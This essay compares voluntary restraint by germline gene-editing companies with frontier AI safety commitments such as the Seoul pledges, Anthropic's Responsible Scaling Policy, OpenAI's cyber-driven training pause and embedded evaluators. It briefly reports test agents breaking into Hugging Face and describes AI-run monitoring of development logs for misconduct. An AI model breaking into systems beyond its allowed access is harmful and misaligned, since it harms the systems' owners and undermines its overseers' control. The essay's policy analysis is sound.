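Manhattan Project, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to end genetic disease and campaigned for changes to the spending rider. Its co-founder Cathy Tie had previously announced a marriage to He Jiankui, though she later said they were never legally married. The short-lived company stopped work at the end of 2025 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict". The other founder, Eriona Hysolli, said they had fallen out over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing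 Startup*, a hostile but detailed account.

Tie launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. The company said it would operate only in the United States, under independent ethics oversight and in line with federal and state rules. According to the same account, she hopes to get around the federal restrictions by using state "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to give patients access to treatments the FDA has not approved. It is far from clear that this would work. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that in September the company was still testing its technology in cells in New York.

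Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, is more open about enhancement, and asks on its website why only the smart should have "smart genes". Its co-founder Chase Denecke suggested in a podcast that it might first run gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Preventive presents itself as more cautious. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also aims to do some public good, and its investors include Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its stated goal is to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions in future children. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the work is still preclinical, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

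The 2019 statement required little of companies with no plans for heritable editing, since even Preventive, which was founded to pursue it, could accept the text with two deletions. If Harrington's account is accurate, Preventive is not editing germline cells for clinical studies. It could also agree to oppose implantation until the safety and ethical questions are answered, since its declared purpose is to answer them. It would have to object to the phrase "solely focused on somatic cell approaches" and to the flat refusal to support implanting an embryo with modified cells.

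### Embryo base editing in 2026

On 1 June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted the most encouraging results so far for anyone who wants to edit embryos. Zimmer (2026) described the work in The New York Times. In 2020 the group had tried to cut out a mutation that causes hereditary blindness using ordinary CRISPR, but the repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost the whole chromosome. This time the researchers used base editors to change two genes in fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos, one that affects cholesterol and one involved in making fetal haemoglobin. They found none of the extensive damage seen with CRISPR, and in some embryos they changed both genes at once.

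Mosaicism remained, because the editors missed their targets in some cells. *Nature* has since published the study. Its first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the aim was to understand how embryos repair DNA, and that many safety questions had to be answered before any clinical use. One co-author works for Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos and predicts traits such as height and intelligence. Nucleus will support the next stage of the research and told Zimmer that it sees itself as a natural route for such technologies into clinical care.

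Fyodor Urnov, who co-wrote the 2015 comment while at Sangamo, accused the researchers of giving "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". The comment had made much the same objection, but the signatories left it out of the 2019 statement. Any of them could have paid for the Columbia experiment without doing anything the statement ruled out.

The results could also weaken the "unless and until" condition, because as the technology improves, a company that wants to proceed will find it easier to claim that the safety questions have been dealt with. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise all three international summits on genome editing, told Undark that the technology was not yet safe and effective enough but was "definitely getting there".

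### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 ARM asked for much more than the companies had offered when it joined ASGCT and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) in calling for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The three organisations wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions, and researchers who ignored the moratorium to lose academic and financial rewards and access to the necessary equipment and materials, according to ARM's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* reported that they also proposed blocking patents on the technology and withdrawing funding from those who pursued it.

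Tim Hunt, who had welcomed the 2019 statement on behalf of Editas, was by then ARM's chief executive. He said the moratorium would help ensure that nobody rushed the decision. It is much easier to check whether a fixed period has ended than whether questions have been answered adequately. But the organisations estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", so they were not predicting that the technology would be ready when the moratorium ended.

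They repeated the call in November, after news reports about companies trying to commercialise heritable editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* called for years of safety data from several generations of non-human primates, and said that even these data would not settle the ethical questions. It urged regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone working outside established ethical and legal frameworks, and asked governments to cooperate against medical tourism. The organisations again feared that such ventures would damage trust in genetic medicine as a whole.

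ARM's reasons had changed little since 2015, but it now proposed a different remedy. In 2019 the companies described their own conduct and offered to support a discussion. By 2025 ARM wanted law and sanctions, which suggests it did not think voluntary promises could control people who had never made them. This is broadly consistent with the earlier warning about extra oversight, since ARM wanted strict rules for germline work and had wanted lighter ones for somatic work. But it left nearly all of the enforcement to others.

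## How the statement compares with voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, have also publicly promised to hold back if the technology becomes too dangerous. Unlike the gene-editing companies, whose promise was about a business they were not in, the AI companies made theirs about their main product.

### What the AI companies promised

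In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), report publicly on what new models could and could not do, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. They did not promise to withhold a model that tested badly. The commitments were to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing.

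Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, praised this promise in particular.

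The Seoul commitments and ARM's "unless and until" wording set opposite defaults. The gene-editing companies treated doubt as a reason to wait. An AI company that signed at Seoul keeps developing its models until it finds that one has reached a threshold, and may then continue only if it judges that its safeguards will keep the remaining risk low enough. If nobody can tell how dangerous a new model is, the company could probably continue under the Seoul commitments, whereas a rule like ARM's would favour stopping.

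Anthropic had already published a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends safety measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

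Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will match their safeguards, and delay until it has. The first promise has almost the same wording as ARM's, but the gene-editing companies' refusal ends when someone has answered the safety questions, while Anthropic's delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if the danger is unchanged.

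OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

### The cost of holding back

The gene-editing companies lost no revenue by signing the 2019 statement, whereas an AI developer that paused for a long time could lose its customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Using AI to build better AI is close to the capability that Anthropic's own safety policy treats as a reason for alarm.

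OpenAI did hold back its own model development in August 2026. Agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

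This was closer to self-restraint than anything the 2019 signatories are known to have done, because OpenAI could have continued and had commercial reasons to. But it acted after a serious incident, and it alone decided how long to wait and what evidence would be enough to resume.

Companies give up less when they accept a narrower limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes models that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Restricting such a model is the nearest AI equivalent to what the gene-editing companies did, since the developer holds back one dangerous use and keeps selling the rest, but it does not slow the development of the next model.

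### How exact the trigger is

The Seoul signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is more than the gene-editing companies offered. Most signatories have not made such assessment possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. For major steps such as a pause, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate".

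Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is much more specific. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A developer progressing at double speed would achieve two successive ninefold gains in one year, or 81-fold.

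Even this definition left room for disagreement. In August 2026 Anthropic reported signs that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

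On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Considering expectations is sensible because the research behind a trend is already done by the time the trend shows up in test results, but it makes the decision harder to check. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

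Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to do ambitious security research and to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, which AI systems will search for signs of misconduct by staff or other AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and to publish risk reports with outside review. Its firmest rule on review applies when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold. A day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed it, though it called this assessment uncertain. Read literally, the rule may not yet apply to any released model. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

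The gene-editing companies made a firm refusal that depends on a vague condition. Anthropic has defined its condition carefully, but meeting it mostly leads to more security, monitoring and reporting.

### Who signed, and who can check

The 2019 statement eventually had 15 signatories, but the people who wanted to edit embryos were not among them. The Seoul list covers far more of the relevant companies. Its original 16 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, though not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Few companies have the enormous computing resources needed to train frontier models, so a small number of signatures can matter. Embryo editing has no such barrier if the estimate of a few thousand dollars per embryo is even roughly right.

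Outsiders also have more to examine at an AI company. The 2019 signatories offered no reports or inspections of their compliance, while some AI developers now publish risk assessments and invite evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

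These arrangements make it harder for a company to misdescribe its work, but don't let the evaluators stop a training run. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally but leaves any slowdown to the industry as a whole.

### The law behind the promises

Dozens of countries had already prohibited heritable editing when the gene-editing companies signed the 2019 statement, whereas AI companies made their promises before the laws were passed. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The influence of the AI companies' promises on legislation is much easier to see than any similar effect of the 2019 statement.

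SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. For comparison, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. Anthropic handles some of SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy may not count as a violation of the law.

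The EU gives companies less freedom to choose their own standard. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks have legal duties under the AI Act and can demonstrate compliance by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria.

Neither system resembles the outright bans on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Governments can still stop a model using powers that don't depend on its developer's promises. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security under an export-control directive.

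### Whether the AI companies kept their word

The clearest failure to keep the AI commitments concerns the promise to publish a safety framework by a set deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had still not published one, including the three Chinese signatories it names, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. No breach of the 2019 gene-editing statement has come to light, but that statement set no deadline.

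In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the sixteen companies that had made the 2023 commitments by the summer of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

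Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. That does not prove they left the weights unguarded, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores mean little, too. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The scores cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise either, and the same difficulty arises with the 2019 statement.

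Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, whether or not the companies followed it. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice, using evidence up to June 2026.

| Assessment | What it scored | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Average, 53% | Apple, 13% |
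| Stelling and colleagues | Strength of written safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices overall | Anthropic, C+ | Median, D- | Mistral, F |

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grading penalised companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Those are fair reservations about the grades, but Anthropic's own policy clearly shows that it weakened its pledge.

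Commentators disagree about whether the 2026 rewrite broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that the earlier policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated such a condition directly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The defenders have a point about the policy's wording, but a pledge to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it before it has to pause.

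Some revisions tightened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose when it had redacted a public report, but it also stopped promising to show the full version to all staff with regular clearance, promising instead to show it to at least 200 employees. Anthropic lists such changes in a public log.

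### Germline editing as a precedent for AI

Some people who want to slow AI development cite germline editing as proof that societies can hold back a feasible technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI researcher Katja Grace listed the genetic manipulation of humans among economically valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, even without explicit coordination. The record since then partly supports this argument. Scientists can edit embryos in the laboratory and no world authority polices them, yet no company openly set out to make gene-edited babies until 2025.

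The comparison with frontier AI commitments is weakest on economic value. The market for edited embryos is small and the technique is still unreliable, so companies have given up little revenue by holding back, and the law has also supported their restraint. Nobody knows whether they would still hold back if the technique were reliable and many parents wanted it. AI developers, by contrast, already have working products and paying customers.

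Competition weakens the comparison further. A company developing a sickle cell treatment does not fall behind in that market because someone else edits embryos, but an AI developer that pauses may lose customers and researchers to a rival. Anthropic argues that such a developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, but it is not obviously wrong.

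In one respect AI should be easier to restrain than germline editing, because a few companies with huge data centres are easier to watch than the world's fertility clinics. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these endorsements depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not settle what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.
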